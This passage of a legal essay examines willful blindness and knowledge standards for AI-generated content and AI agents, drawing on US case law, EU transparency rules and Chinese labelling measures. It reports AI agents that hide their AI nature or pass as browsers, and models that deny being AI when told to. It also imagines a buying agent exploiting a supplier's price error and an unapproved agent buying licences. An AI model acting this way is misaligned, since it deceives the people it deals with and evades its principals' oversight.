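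The trial judge told the jury that it could convict even if Jewell didn't know about the drugs, provided that his ignorance came entirely from "a conscious purpose to avoid learning the truth". The appeals court upheld the conviction by nine votes to four. The majority argued that people ordinarily say they "know" things without being absolutely certain of them, and that drug couriers would exploit any rule that made deliberate ignorance a defence.

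Kennedy thought the instruction left out two safeguards. It didn't require Jewell to have been aware of a high probability that the car contained drugs, and it didn't require the jury to acquit him if he actually believed it contained none. Kennedy imagined a child on holiday in Mexico whose mother hands him a gift-wrapped package. The child may firmly intend to carry it home without finding out what is inside, but he is innocent unless he thinks it very probably contains drugs.

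Both safeguards come from the *Model Penal Code*. Under its rule, a person knows a fact if he is aware of a high probability that it exists, unless he actually believes that it doesn't. The rule doesn't require him to have done anything to avoid learning the truth. It covers existing facts, such as whether an AI made a picture, but not the future results of a person's conduct.

The Ninth Circuit returned to the subject in *United States v. Heredia* (2007). Carmen Heredia was driving her aunt's car through Arizona when border agents found 349 pounds of marijuana in the trunk. She had noticed a smell of detergent before setting off, and she hadn't believed her aunt's explanation that fabric softener had spilled. She testified that she began to suspect drugs only after passing the last exit before the checkpoint, when it was too dangerous to pull over.

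The court upheld Heredia's conviction and held that prosecutors must prove that a defendant was aware of a high probability that a fact was true and deliberately avoided learning the truth. They don't have to prove that the defendant did this in order to have a defence later. The majority thought the word "deliberately" already protected people who can't investigate safely or have no real choice. The jury could convict Heredia because it didn't have to believe her account of when she became suspicious or why she drove on.

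Judge Kleinfeld agreed with the result but wanted to require the prosecution to prove the motive. He pointed out that a jury could convict Heredia of knowing there was marijuana in the car, even though a judge wouldn't have let her testify to that at someone else's trial, because she only suspected it.

The versions therefore differ mainly in what the person has to do:

| Version | What the person must believe | What the person must do | What excuses the person |
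|---|---|---|---|
| Model Penal Code | The fact is highly probable | Nothing | Actually believing the opposite |
| *Heredia* | The fact is highly probable | Deliberately avoid the truth, for whatever reason | Actually believing the opposite, or mere carelessness |
| Kleinfeld | The fact is so | Avoid confirming it, in order to be able to deny knowledge | Mistake, negligence or recklessness |
| *Global-Tech* | The fact is highly probable | Take deliberate actions to avoid learning it | No separate excuse named |

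Suppose the magazine editor is almost certain that the woman in the subscription advertisement is artificial. She asks nobody and lets the page go to the printer. Under the Code, she knows that the woman is artificial. Under *Global-Tech*, she probably isn't willfully blind, because she took no action to avoid learning the truth, though a jury might infer that she actually knew. Under *Heredia*, the answer depends on whether she deliberately chose not to ask. The majority said that a parcel carrier may be liable for failing to investigate a package that leaks white powder, so an omission can apparently be enough in the Ninth Circuit.

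*Global-Tech* didn't remove this uncertainty. Alito wrote that all the appeals courts appeared to agree on the two requirements, but in a footnote he quoted a Seventh Circuit decision that accepted strong suspicion with "active indifference to the truth". In a 2017 Ninth Circuit case on FindLaw, about drugs inside two wheels of cheese, the judges asked whether the defendant had taken "deliberate actions". The Ninth Circuit's current model jury instruction, *4.9 Deliberate Ignorance*, keeps the older phrase "deliberately avoided learning the truth". It also requires jurors to acquit a defendant who was only "negligent, careless, or foolish".

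It is unclear whether New York's courts would apply any version of willful blindness to the state's advertising law, because the legislature wrote "actual knowledge". Kennedy's objection is strongest against a statute with that wording. But in the pension case *Intel v. Sulyma*, the US Supreme Court left companies free to argue that evidence of willful blindness supports a finding of "actual knowledge", and the Second Circuit has accepted the doctrine under a copyright law that uses the same phrase. A New York judge would also notice that, without the doctrine, an advertiser could escape the duty by ordering its design agency to keep quiet.

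### Whether blindness is as bad as knowledge

The usual justification for the doctrine is moral. The *Jewell* majority wrote that "deliberate ignorance and positive knowledge are equally culpable", and Alito described this as the traditional rationale. Kennedy was less sure. He compared a lawyer who knowingly helps a client lie in court with one who avoids learning whether the client is lying, and thought it far from obvious that they are equally to blame. The answer might depend on the lawyer's reasons for not finding out.

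Academics have criticized treating willful blindness as knowledge on both moral and legal grounds. Ira Robbins argued in 1990 that deliberate ignorance is closer to recklessness than to knowledge. Douglas Husak and Craig Callender, whose 1994 article Kennedy cited, accepted that some willfully ignorant people are as blameworthy as those who know, but denied that all of them are. They also thought that convicting such people under a statute requiring knowledge violates the principle that only the legislature defines crimes. Alexander Sarch defends a narrower version of the moral claim in *Criminally Ignorant* (2019), arguing that acting in willful ignorance is as bad as acting knowingly only when the person's failure to find out was a serious enough breach of a duty to do so.

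Sarch's version gives sensible answers for AI content. An editor who refuses to open the original file of a picture showing a candidate taking a bribe has neglected something that matters a great deal, and it is hard to see why she should be better off than an editor who opened it. The same refusal is a small failing if the picture shows a village flower show. Her reasons for not looking also matter. Suppose the magazine runs a short-story competition, and the editor has a colleague remove names and file data so that a famous author gets no advantage. She becomes nearly certain that one entry is AI-made, and she has deliberately arranged not to see evidence that might confirm it. Her innocent motive doesn't matter under *Heredia*, but it does seem to make her less blameworthy, at least until she has picked the winner and no longer has any reason not to look.

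An advertiser who knows that the model in his ad is artificial and leaves off the label has shown that certainty doesn't stop him. Among advertisers who avoid finding out, some would add the label if they were sure, while others stay ignorant because they intend to publish without it either way. A general claim that willful blindness is as blameworthy as knowledge treats all these advertisers alike.

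Even if the moral claim were true, it wouldn't show what a particular statute means. Judge Graber, dissenting in *Heredia*, listed federal crimes for which Congress had written "having reasonable cause to believe" or "in reckless disregard", and inferred that "knowingly" on its own meant something stricter. Minnesota's deepfake law shows how easily a legislature can write in a lower standard. Prosecutors have little use for willful blindness where a law already covers recklessness, since a willfully blind person is nearly always reckless too. The doctrine therefore matters mainly under laws that require knowledge.

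### Suspicion about a pile and suspicion about an item

Kleinfeld worried that *Heredia* would make parcel companies felons. FedEx knows that some of its packages must contain drugs, and it chooses not to open them, to save time and avoid offending customers. The majority replied that a tiny percentage of suspect packages doesn't make it highly probable that any particular one contains drugs, though a package that leaks white powder is different.

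A magazine editor is in a similar position to FedEx. If she knows that 3 per cent of the articles she receives are almost wholly AI-written, that alone doesn't make her willfully blind about any one of them. To be willfully blind, she must have evidence about the article itself. A chatbot's offer to make the tone warmer, left by mistake at the end of the text, would be as clear a sign as powder leaking from a package. A flag from a detector is usually weaker evidence.

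Courts have been cautious even when the suspect share is large. In *Tiffany v. eBay* (2010), the jeweller Tiffany had bought items sold under its name on eBay and reported that 73.1 per cent of those bought in 2004 and 75.5 per cent of those bought in 2005 were counterfeit. The trial judge criticised the method but accepted that a significant portion of the "Tiffany" silver jewellery was fake. The Second Circuit still ruled for eBay on trademark infringement, because eBay needed "contemporary knowledge of which particular listings are infringing" to be liable. eBay never handled the goods, and a substantial number of the Tiffany items on the site were genuine.

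The same court explained this requirement more fully in *Viacom International, Inc. v. YouTube, Inc.* (2012), a case about roughly 79,000 video clips. The DMCA, the copyright law from the *Vimeo* case, rewards prompt removal, which is possible only if a website knows which clips infringe. Knowing about infringement in general wasn't enough, even though the trial judge had thought a jury could find that YouTube's owners also "welcomed" it.

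This reasoning has less force when the duty is to attach a label. The advertiser whose stock library contains 999 computer-made faces and one real model can comply without knowing which face is which, by labeling every advertisement and being wrong once in a thousand. The share of artificial faces is also so high that the *Heredia* majority's answer to Kleinfeld doesn't help him. On the philosophers' accounts he doesn't know that a given face is artificial, but he is aware of a high probability that it is, and that is knowledge under the Code. For willful blindness under *Global-Tech*, he would also have to avoid finding out, for example by telling the library not to send the captions.

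*Tiffany* contains a warning for companies that do that on a larger scale. The judges wrote that if eBay had reason to suspect counterfeits and had "intentionally shielded itself from discovering the offending listings", a court might well have charged it with knowledge. They agreed that eBay hadn't done so. It spent up to $20 million a year on safety tools, ran a "fraud engine" with about 90 keywords for Tiffany goods alone, and took down reported listings within 24 hours. According to Secondary Trademark Infringement's *Summary and Analysis of Tiffany v. eBay*, this investment ruled out willful blindness.

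The video platform that scores every upload keeps its staff away from the log, so nobody there believes anything about the clip that scored 0.93. On the wording in *Tiffany*, general suspicion combined with deliberate avoidance of the details might count as knowledge. But *Global-Tech*, decided a year later, requires a belief that a particular fact is highly probable, and the trademark rule in *Tiffany* already covered companies with "reason to know". The platform would therefore have a fair defence under a law that requires actual knowledge. That defence would be weaker if its managers knew that the log named clips that were almost certainly AI-made and had barred staff from opening it for that reason.

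### Ways of not finding out

An editor who declines to run a free detector on an article that she has no reason to doubt meets neither part of the *Global-Tech* test. If she does have strong reasons to doubt it, the closest parallel is Viacom's argument that YouTube was willfully blind because it didn't run a filtering program over its servers. According to Public Knowledge, an American internet policy group, the trial judge rejected this argument outright, and the appeals court, the Second Circuit, agreed that the copyright law doesn't oblige sites to monitor. But the Second Circuit also ruled that willful blindness can, in appropriate circumstances, show knowledge of specific infringements. On remand the trial court found no such willful blindness by YouTube, according to Midpage's *Viacom International Inc. v. YouTube* (2013).

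That protection comes from a clause in the DMCA, and New York's advertising law has no equivalent. But the requirement of "deliberate actions" makes it hard to call someone willfully blind for not opening a program. Time also matters, as it did for Heredia. If the editor first notices the gibberish shop signs ten minutes before the page closes, she may not have time to get the original file from the freelancer, but she does have time to run a detector that takes a few seconds.

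Switching a detector off is an action, so the dispute is about what the person believed and why they did it. Suppose a shoe shop owner runs every picture from his agency through a good AI-image detector, and it flags nine of the last ten. He cancels it the day before the next picture arrives. He has strong reason to think the next one will be AI-made, and the timing suggests he didn't want to know. The case would be much weaker if the detector's price had just doubled, or if the photographer of the last flagged picture had then produced her camera files. Under *Heredia* an innocent motive is not a defence in itself, but it makes it less likely that he was trying to avoid the truth.

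Whether stripping signed metadata from a picture counts as willful blindness depends on what the advertiser knew or suspected. If he read that an image generator made the picture and then deleted the record, he already knew, and the deletion only hides the evidence. If his publishing system strips metadata from every file to make pages load faster, as many do, he hasn't decided anything about this picture. He is willfully blind if he strongly suspects that AI made the picture and tells an assistant to "clean" the file before he looks at it. He can't say that the check was unreliable, because a valid record naming the generator would have identified the source with almost no risk of error.

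An instruction to contractors not to mention AI most resembles Sham's silence towards his lawyer, because both keep information from someone to whom it would matter. But the instruction doesn't prove that the owner who gives it believes any particular picture is AI-generated. If the agency uses AI for half its work, he is reckless about each advertisement but doesn't think it highly probable that a given one contains an artificial woman. His position changes if he orders a picture of a model in his shoes for $40, for the next morning, from an agency with no photographer. He may also have a legitimate reason for the instruction, since some clients don't care which tools a designer uses and some designers treat their methods as trade secrets.

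Choosing a weak detector can be a way to avoid knowing while appearing diligent. Jewell searched the car, then told a federal agent that since he had found nothing, he assumed the people at the border wouldn't either. He may have learned more from the search about his chances of getting across the border than about what the car carried. An editor does something similar if she tries one detector after another until one returns "human", or tests only a 40-word paragraph because she knows that detectors do badly on short texts. The closest parallel to the fryer case is an editor who sends a forensic examiner a compressed copy of a photograph while the original is in her inbox. But someone who picks a bad detector because it is free, without knowing that it is bad, is only careless.

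These examples also show that the doctrine doesn't cover everyone who avoids the truth. An advertiser who thinks a model is about as likely as not to be artificial, and takes care never to find out, doesn't believe there is a high probability that it is. He is reckless, but under New York's law he owes no penalty. *Contributory Copyright Infringement* (2026), a student article written shortly before the Cox ruling, complains that a standard of "actual knowledge only" encourages willful blindness among AI companies. The doctrine can correct that only for people who were already nearly sure of the truth.

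### Checks that can't settle the question

Someone accused of skipping a check may answer that the check couldn't have told them anything for certain. Whether this is a good answer depends on how likely they already thought it was that the content or actions came from an AI, and willful blindness requires that they thought it highly likely.

Suppose the editor thinks there is a 90 per cent chance that an AI wrote the freelancer's article, and she can use one of the four tests in the table. The first is a poor detector, assumed to catch 80 per cent of AI text, with the 61 per cent false-positive rate that the 2023 study found on essays by non-native speakers. The second has Originality.ai's rates from Epoch AI's test. The third is a strong detector that catches 90 per cent of AI articles and wrongly flags 0.03 per cent of human ones. The fourth looks for a text watermark. It finds 95 per cent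 of marks and wrongly reports a mark in 1 per cent of unmarked texts, but only half of AI-written articles carry a mark that it can read.

| Test | Chance of AI after a positive result | Chance of AI after a negative result |
|---|---|---|
| Poor detector | 92% | 82% |
| Originality.ai's rates | 99.5% | 63% |
| Strong detector | Over 99.9% | 47% |
| Watermark lookup | 99.8% | 83% |

None of the tests can rule out that an AI wrote the article. Even after a negative result from the strong detector, the chance that one did is close to 50%. The editor is therefore right that no test would have settled the question, if settling it means being able to establish either answer.

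But willful blindness concerns a person who avoids *confirming* what they already think probable, so the column of positive results is the relevant one. With every test except the poor detector, a positive result would have turned a strong suspicion into near certainty, because false positives matter little when an article is already very likely to be AI-made. The fact that detectors make mistakes is therefore a poor excuse for an editor who was 90 per cent sure. It is a good excuse for an editor with a mild suspicion, but that editor doesn't need one because they never thought AI use probable.

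The poor detector is different, because its flag would have raised her confidence only from 90 per cent to 92. Running it would have taught her almost nothing, so a court shouldn't count skipping it as avoidance.

The watermark lookup would detect a mark in fewer than half of AI-written articles, so a blank result would hardly change the editor's mind. But a mark would be close to conclusive. If she has access to the tool, is nearly sure that the writer used ChatGPT, and decides not to paste in the text, she can't defend herself by pointing out how often such tools find nothing. She can defend herself if the magazine has no access, as most don't. Similarly, most files have no signed record, but looking for one takes a few seconds, and a valid record that names a generator nearly settles the question.

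Willful blindness depends on what this editor thought, while these calculations describe what a well-informed editor would think. If she sincerely distrusted all detectors, her decision wasn't an attempt to avoid the truth. A prosecutor would have to show that she expected the test to work. Her earlier reliance on it would be good evidence, as would a message asking a colleague not to run it "until after we've published".

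### Disbelieving a flag

An editor who runs the detector and gets a flag has not yet avoided any evidence. If she prints the article anyway, she will probably argue that she thought the flag was a false positive.

An editor who doubts a detector's flag will often be right. With Originality.ai's error rates, a flag is right only 18 per cent of the time if one article in a hundred is AI-made, and 96 per cent of the time if half are. In the first case, an editor who concludes that the freelancer wrote the article himself has drawn the correct inference. Two editors can therefore see the same flag when only one of them is aware of a high probability that the article is AI-made.

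Kennedy's point that someone can accept the high probability and still conclude otherwise makes sense when the probability describes flags in general and the person has other information about this writer. The editor may know that 96 per cent of flags are correct, and also that the same detector flagged three of this freelancer's articles from 2019. She may have watched him dictate the piece over the phone. The Model Penal Code's exception for someone who "actually believes" the opposite protects her, as does the Ninth Circuit's jury instruction.

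In *Viacom*, the Second Circuit quoted an earlier ruling that a belief can defeat actual knowledge even if it is unreasonable. So an editor who believes a freelancer didn't use AI only because he seems honest doesn't have actual knowledge that he did. She may still be negligent, and she could be liable under a law that covers recklessness if she noticed the risk before dismissing it.

If a rule excuses unreasonable beliefs, people can falsely claim to hold them, so juries have to judge sincerity from conduct. An editor who rejects every flagged article from strangers, but calls the flag a false positive when it lands on her most popular columnist, will have trouble explaining the difference. Her claim will also be harder to believe if she pays the columnist less for the flagged piece or warns the fact-checker to look for invented quotations. It may be most damaging if the columnist offers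 his drafts to prove the flag wrong and she tells him not to send them, since the drafts are the evidence most likely to show whether she was right to trust him.

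## Knowing that an AI is acting

Suppose one of the shoe shops also sells online, and forbids customers to buy its limited editions through AI agents, programs that carry out tasks such as shopping on a person's behalf. Its website receives an order for a pair of trainers, consisting of a product code, a size, an address and a card number. The order contains no prose for a style detector to analyse, and it can't carry a watermark because there is only one way to write "size 42". Logins and share trades pose the same problem. An agent's messages do contain prose, but many are too short for the EU's Code of Practice to require a mark.

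The shop therefore has to rely on what the program discloses about itself, the technical traces it leaves, and any records that others keep.

### What a website can see

A request for a web page carries a user-agent string, a line of text that names the program making the request. Whoever runs the program can put anything there. *Identifying AI Web Scrapers Using Canary Tokens* (2026) reports one string that names DuckDuckGo's DuckAssistBot and gives a web address for it, and another that looks like one from the Edge browser on an ordinary Mac.

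A request can also falsely use an AI system's name. In *Agent-Targeted Cloaking on the Web*, Chen, Chen and Karray (2026) visited the 10,000 most popular websites under the name ChatGPT-User, which OpenAI's page fetcher uses, though their requests had nothing to do with OpenAI. They compared the results with those of a browser that differed only in its name. The sites served ChatGPT-User the same page as the browser 74 per cent of the time, served it a different page 5 per cent of the time, and refused the other requests. When the researchers used the name of the Firefox browser instead, only 0.5 per cent refused. A company that wants its agent to reach websites therefore has a good reason to let it pass as a browser.

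Some companies publish the network addresses that their agents use, so that a site can check whether a request came from them. This check seems to affect which pages an agent can get. Anthropic's own fetcher, working from a published address, received 77 per cent of the pages that researchers had been refused when they imitated it. But an agent that runs inside a customer's own browser uses the customer's home network address, so the address doesn't distinguish its requests from the customer's.

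Technical errors can also reveal that an agent is acting. *Whose Agent Are You* (2026) examined six agents. A browser attaches short notes to each request about how the request arose, for example whether the user clicked a link. In 89 per cent of the requests from an agent called Browser Use, these notes didn't fit together as a real browser's would. Another agent, Skyvern, looked almost like a real browser. A mismatch is therefore good evidence that a program is acting, but finding none is weak evidence that the request came from a person, and developers can fix a mismatch once they read about it.

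The shop would also mistake some people for agents. If 20 of 1,000 orders came from agents, and a behavioural test caught 90 per cent of those and wrongly flagged 1 per cent of the rest, about a third of the flagged orders would be from human customers. *FEND* (2026), which deals with software that makes phone calls and must work out whether a person has answered, treats mistaking a person for a machine as the worse error, because the software may talk over the person or hang up on them. It therefore caps the share of people that a detector may wrongly flag. It also acknowledges that an operator can easily avoid detection by changing the pacing of the conversation.

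The best evidence is a signed request. *FP-Agent* (2026) describes a scheme called Web Bot Auth, in which the agent cryptographically signs part of each request. A valid signature leaves little doubt about whose system sent the request, though it doesn't prove that the customer wanted these trainers. Signing is voluntary, so a missing signature shows almost nothing.

The shop's account records are the least useful evidence of whether a customer or her AI agent placed an order. They show the right password, the saved card and the usual address in both cases, because the customer gives her agent access to all of these when she lets it use her account. She knows whether she placed the order herself, and the agent's maker may have a log, but the shop can rely only on what she tells it, if it asks.

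### How often agents disclose that they are AI

*The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) documented 30 widely used agents as of the end of 2025. For 21 of them, it found no documented practice of telling users or third parties by default that they were dealing with an AI. Makers of agents for businesses generally left disclosure to their customers. Only seven agents published stable names and network addresses, and six used browser-like names and home or local addresses. ChatGPT Agent was the only one that signed its requests.

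The Index relies on public documents and correspondence with the companies. The team didn't test how the agents behaved, so some of the 21 may disclose more than their documentation suggests. The figures also predate the EU's disclosure duty, which has applied since 2 August 2026.

In *Disclosure By Design*, Gausen, Wallbridge and colleagues (2026), most of them at the UK's AI Security Institute, tested whether models admit to being AI when asked, using 7,000 text and 42,000 voice cases. Models often did so under a plain instruction such as "You are a helpful assistant", much less often when playing a character, and almost never when instructed to hide it. The researchers counted only questions of fact, such as "Are you a human?". They accept a yes to "Are you my girlfriend?" as role-play.

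When a recipient asks whether they are dealing with an AI, a yes is close to conclusive, since few people would claim to be one. A no is much weaker evidence, because an AI would also say it if its operator had told it to lie. Asking is still useful, because many operators give no such instruction.

Sellers have a motive to hide that an agent is an AI. *Selling in the Wild* (2026), a field trial in which AI sales agents identified themselves in their greeting, cites earlier research showing that early disclosure reduces purchases. Given the refusals that Chen and colleagues measured, an agent that discloses it is an AI can lose access to the shop as well as the sale.

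### What the EU requires people to be told

Article 50(1) of the EU's AI Act tries to remove that disadvantage by requiring providers to design systems that interact directly with people so that those people learn they are dealing with an AI. Disclosure isn't required where, given the circumstances, this is obvious to a person who is "reasonably well-informed, observant and circumspect".

The exception resembles constructive knowledge, since it depends on what a reasonable person would have noticed. But here the recipient's presumed awareness excuses the provider, so a generous reading would leave the recipient worse off. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (July 2026) therefore read it narrowly. An interaction is obvious only if an average member of the likely audience would have "almost no doubt". It isn't enough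 that people know chatbots exist. If children, elderly people or people with disabilities may use the system and would be less likely to realize it is an AI, the provider can't rely on the exception. A coding assistant available only to professional developers meets this standard, but a chatbot on a shop's help page doesn't.

*Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026) describes an experiment that shows how much the narrow reading matters. Of 509 participants who chatted without seeing an AI label, 98 per cent later said that they had been talking to a chatbot. Even at that rate, 2,000 of a help page's 100,000 visitors would not recognise the chatbot, and they are probably the people whom the label is for.

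The same participants were unreliable about whether they had seen a label. Nearly 30 per cent of those who saw no label remembered one, compared with 98 per cent of those who did see one. Suppose a customer and a company later disagree about whether a chat carried a label, and the two possibilities start out equally likely. If the customer remembers a label, the probability that there was one rises only to 77 per cent. Not remembering one is much stronger evidence, and lowers the probability to about 3 per cent. Participants answered at the end of the same survey, so a customer's memory months later would presumably be less reliable. A company that wants to prove disclosure should keep a record of what the screen showed.

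Under the guidelines, agents have to disclose that they are AI and whom they are acting for. If an agent emails the magazine editor to negotiate a freelancer's fee, it should identify itself as an AI and name the freelancer. If its maker can't tell whether it will deal with people, the maker must build it to disclose wherever it is reasonably likely to be doing so. The agent must also answer truthfully when someone asks. A hidden watermark or a line in the terms and conditions is not enough.

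The requirement to name the person is the easier of the two to challenge. In its summary of Article 50(1), the Commission mentions only that people must be told they are interacting with an AI system. It derives the rest from the need for accountability. The guidelines aren't binding, so the EU's Court of Justice could disagree.

The duty is also limited to interactions with people. An agent that orders trainers through an automated checkout doesn't interact with a person, so Article 50(1) doesn't require it to disclose anything to the shop. If the agent uses a chat window where the shop's staff answer questions, the duty applies.

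### Amazon and Perplexity

The main American dispute about agents began with one that did not identify itself. Perplexity, an AI company, makes a browser called Comet, whose assistant can shop for the user. According to Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder* (2026), Amazon said before the release that Perplexity's AI products had no permission to use the Amazon store. Perplexity declined to use a user-agent string that would have let Amazon identify and block the assistant. Amazon sued in November 2025, alleging among other things that the agent logged into customers' accounts (Sheridan, Brooks and colleagues, 2026). In March 2026 a district court barred the assistant from the store while the case continued.

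The Ninth Circuit lifted that injunction on 4 August. The federal anti-hacking law, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, punishes "whoever" intentionally accesses a computer without authorisation, and the judges read "whoever" to mean a person. The assistant takes screenshots of the user's browser, sends them to Perplexity's servers and receives instructions about where to click. Only the user's browser communicates with Amazon. The court concluded that the user accesses Amazon's computers and that the assistant is a tool. It also worried that Amazon's reading could make people criminals just for using such a browser.

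Amazon asked the full court to reconsider, calling the tool "uniquely reckless" (Law360, *Amazon Wants Full 9th Circ. To Rethink Block On Perplexity AI*). On 10 September the court left its ruling in place (MediaPost, *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity*, 2026). Rijo (2026) concludes in *Amazon loses injunction blocking Perplexity's AI shopping agent* that retailers now face agent traffic that no statute lets them bar.

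That goes too far, because the ruling concerned a preliminary injunction and the court wrote that it was not creating "a new legal regime governing agentic AI". The court might decide differently if an agent's own servers contacted the shop. It left Amazon free to enforce its terms of service. Ropes & Gray cites an earlier case in which LinkedIn failed to stop a data company, hiQ, under the same anti-hacking law. LinkedIn later obtained $500,000 and a permanent injunction after a court found that hiQ had broken its user agreement.

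A claim under the terms of service would raise the question of knowledge again. Amazon has known from the start that Comet users shop in its store, much as eBay knew that some of its "Tiffany" silver was fake. But Amazon cannot tell which orders the assistant placed. To enforce a ban against a particular customer, it would need that customer's admission, behaviour that revealed the assistant, or records from Perplexity, whose servers receive the screenshots. For the same reason, a shop can hardly be at fault for "knowingly" accepting an order from an agent if the agent's maker has chosen not to identify it.

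### What a firm has to know about its own agent

Contract law mostly doesn't require a company to know about each contract it makes through a machine. When a driver puts money into a ticket machine at a car park, the owner has a contract with a customer he has never heard of. Lord Denning explained in 1971 that the owner makes the offer by holding the machine out as ready to take money. In 2007 an English court applied similar reasoning to software that issued insurance policies automatically. The insurers had set the criteria and invited brokers to use the program, so the policies bound the insurers even when they didn't know the policies had been issued.

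Knowledge matters when one side claims that the contract was a mistake. The Singapore Court of Appeal (2020) dealt with such a claim in *Quoine v. B2C2*. Quoine ran a cryptocurrency exchange where B2C2 traded using software. B2C2's programmer, Mr Boonen, had set the software to offer ether, a cryptocurrency, at about 10 bitcoin each, far above the market price, whenever the exchange's list of orders ran nearly empty. In April 2017, after Quoine had failed to make necessary changes to its systems, the exchange began force-closing customers' positions and bought ether for them at the best price available, which was B2C2's. Quoine cancelled the trades, and B2C2 sued.

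Under Singapore law, a contract is void if one party actually knew that the other was mistaken about a fundamental term. A court may also set it aside if that party didn't know but should have, and behaved unconscionably. Nobody at B2C2 knew that the trades were happening. Quoine asked the judges to imagine the traders meeting face to face just before the deal, when both would have seen that the price was absurd. The judges refused because the parties had chosen to trade without a final check of that kind.

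The court examined the state of mind of the programmer, Boonen. The programs were deterministic, meaning that the same input always produced the same output, so their actions could be traced to the instructions someone had given them. The court considered whether Boonen knew, or should have known, when he wrote the software that its offers would "only ever be accepted by a party operating under a mistake", and whether he meant to profit from that. It ruled for B2C2, finding that he had set the price mainly to protect the company if something unexpected happened. The judges also relied on an email he sent the next morning with the subject line "Major Quoine database breakdown, please call us urgently", which suggested that he had not planned to exploit such a mistake.

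Critics of this approach had objected that a programmer can't know about a mistake that hasn't happened yet. The court replied that he only needs to foresee the type of mistake, not its details. It also counted anything he learned after writing the program but before the contract was made, because otherwise he could discover the error and leave the software running to exploit it.

The approach is harder to apply to an AI agent that decides for itself what to pay. The law firm Kingsley Napley thought the trial court's task in *Quoine* might have been much harder if the computer had set the price limits. Suppose a shoe shop's owner tells a buying agent to restock boots for at most $60 a pair. The agent finds a supplier who has left off a zero and offers them at $6. It buys 500 pairs and writes in its log, which the owner never reads, that the price is probably a typing error.

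If the owner had told the agent to look out for pricing errors, he would clearly have known of the mistake under *Quoine*, since he had this type of mistake in mind. With the instruction he actually gave, he knew nothing of it. The note in the log doesn't change that, just as a video platform doesn't know where a clip came from if nobody has read the detector score. A court could still ask whether a reasonable owner would have set the agent to stop and check when a price looked wrong. If so, the owner would have constructive knowledge, but under Singapore law the supplier would also have to show that he behaved unconscionably. A supplier may therefore be worse off dealing with an agent than with a human buyer who noticed the error and kept quiet.

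The same method helps with New York's advertising law. If the owner tells an agent to use an image generator to make weekly advertisements showing "happy customers in our boots", he knows they will contain artificial people, whether or not he looks at them. If he asks only for advertisements that promote the boots, he doesn't know that this week's advertisement includes a person, even though he could find out in seconds.

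Owners can't always find out so easily. Staufer and colleagues found that ten of the 30 agents they studied had detailed records of each action and six had summaries. For many business agents, the public documents didn't show whether customers could monitor individual tasks. A firm that buys such an agent is less likely to know later what the agent did, and a court could reasonably consider that choice when deciding what the firm should have known.

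Crimes are harder still, because most require a guilty state of mind. In *The AI Criminal Mastermind*, Krook (2026) describes a user who gives an agent a lawful goal that it pursues by criminal means, perhaps by hiring people online who don't know they are helping with a crime. Agents already hire people for harmless errands. In February 2026, one advertised on a site called RentAHuman for someone to meet "my human David" outside a Barcelona club with a cold Pepsi. Krook would hold users liable without fault for risks that are common knowledge. That would close the gap in liability, but it would also make users liable for things they neither wanted nor could have foreseen in detail. Recklessness is a better basis for liability when the user knows the agent has misbehaved before.

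### An agent the employer never approved

A magazine's picture assistant has authority to buy photographs. The magazine forbids its staff to use AI agents, but he connects one to his work email and to the magazine's account at a photo library. While he is at lunch, the agent buys a $900 licence and writes to a freelancer agreeing to pay $1,200 for a portrait. Nobody else at the magazine knows about the agent.

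The magazine probably has to pay for both. The ticket-machine and insurance cases don't quite cover this, because the car park and the insurers had chosen to contract through a machine and the magazine hadn't. But the magazine had opened the library account, and the employee who controlled it had the job of buying pictures. The library couldn't see that a program was clicking, and the magazine could have supervised its own staff. The magazine would have a better case if a receptionist with no authority to buy anything had found the password.

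Whether the magazine knows that an AI acted is a separate question. The assistant knows that the agent is running, but not what it has bought. An American federal court would probably attribute his knowledge to the magazine because he acquired it while doing his job. If a rule forbade companies from "knowingly" letting an AI negotiate without disclosing it, the magazine could break the rule because of one disobedient employee.

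Under EU law, the question is instead who the deployer is, and the Commission's guidelines don't deal with this case directly. They explain that a company has authority over a system if it takes responsibility for the decision to use it and for how it is used. The magazine had banned agents. Employees who follow their employer's instructions aren't deployers themselves, but the assistant was defying them, and his use of the agent wasn't purely personal either. Read literally, the law makes him the deployer, which would put duties designed for companies on a junior member of staff. That result is tolerable only if the ban was genuine. If his manager had seen colleagues use agents for months and said nothing, the magazine has in practice accepted them, even if its handbook forbids them.

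The freelancer's right to be told doesn't depend on any of this, because Article 50(1) binds the agent's provider. If the provider has complied, the email offering $1,200 discloses that an AI wrote it and for whom, and the magazine may find out from her reply.

Suppose she doesn't reply, and the manager sees a monthly subscription to the agent on the assistant's expenses. That gives her a reason to ask him, and if she doesn't, she may be negligent. The next day the IT department shows her that his account sent 40 individually written emails in one minute. She can now hardly doubt that a program is sending them. If she tells the IT department to stop reporting such things, she is willfully blind. If she lets the agent carry on because the pictures are arriving faster, the magazine can no longer rely on its ban. By the reasoning in *Quoine*, what she learned before the next contract counts,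 just as Boonen's knowledge would have counted against him if he had discovered the exchange's fault and left his software running.

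## Duties to find out before publishing or relying on content

Every legal standard from actual knowledge down to "should have known" depends on what someone thought, or what a careful person would have thought. Lawmakers can avoid most of that difficulty by imposing a duty of inquiry, which requires people to take stated steps to find out before acting and penalises those who don't. If a rule required the magazine editor to ask her freelancer how he made the photograph and to keep his reply, a court could check whether the email existed instead of working out what she thought of the gibberish shop signs.

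Choosing which step to require is harder. A check that often gives wrong answers can do more harm than no check, and the rule must also specify what the person has to do with the result. China, India and the European Union have recently made quite different choices.

### Labels that state the evidence

China's rules have applied since 1 September 2025. Under the translated text in AGORA's *Measures for Labeling of AI-Generated Synthetic Content* (2025), a company that generates content with AI must put a hidden label in the file's metadata, with its name or code and a reference number. A platform that distributes the file must look for that label. What it tells viewers depends on what it finds:

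| Evidence | Notice to viewers |
|---|---|
| The hidden label shows that the content is AI-generated | It is AI-generated |
| No hidden label, but the uploader declares AI use | It might be AI-generated |
| Neither, but the platform detects a visible label or other traces of AI | It is suspected of being AI-generated |
| None of these | None |

The law blog Inside Privacy (2025) calls the three groups confirmed, possible and suspected. The platform must also record the group in the file, so a suspected video need not be treated as confirmed when it moves to another site.

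Under this design, the platform does not have to decide whether it knows that content is AI-made. If someone uploads the editor's photograph with no hidden label and no declaration, and the platform spots the gibberish signs, it adds a notice that the picture is suspected of being AI-made, which is accurate.

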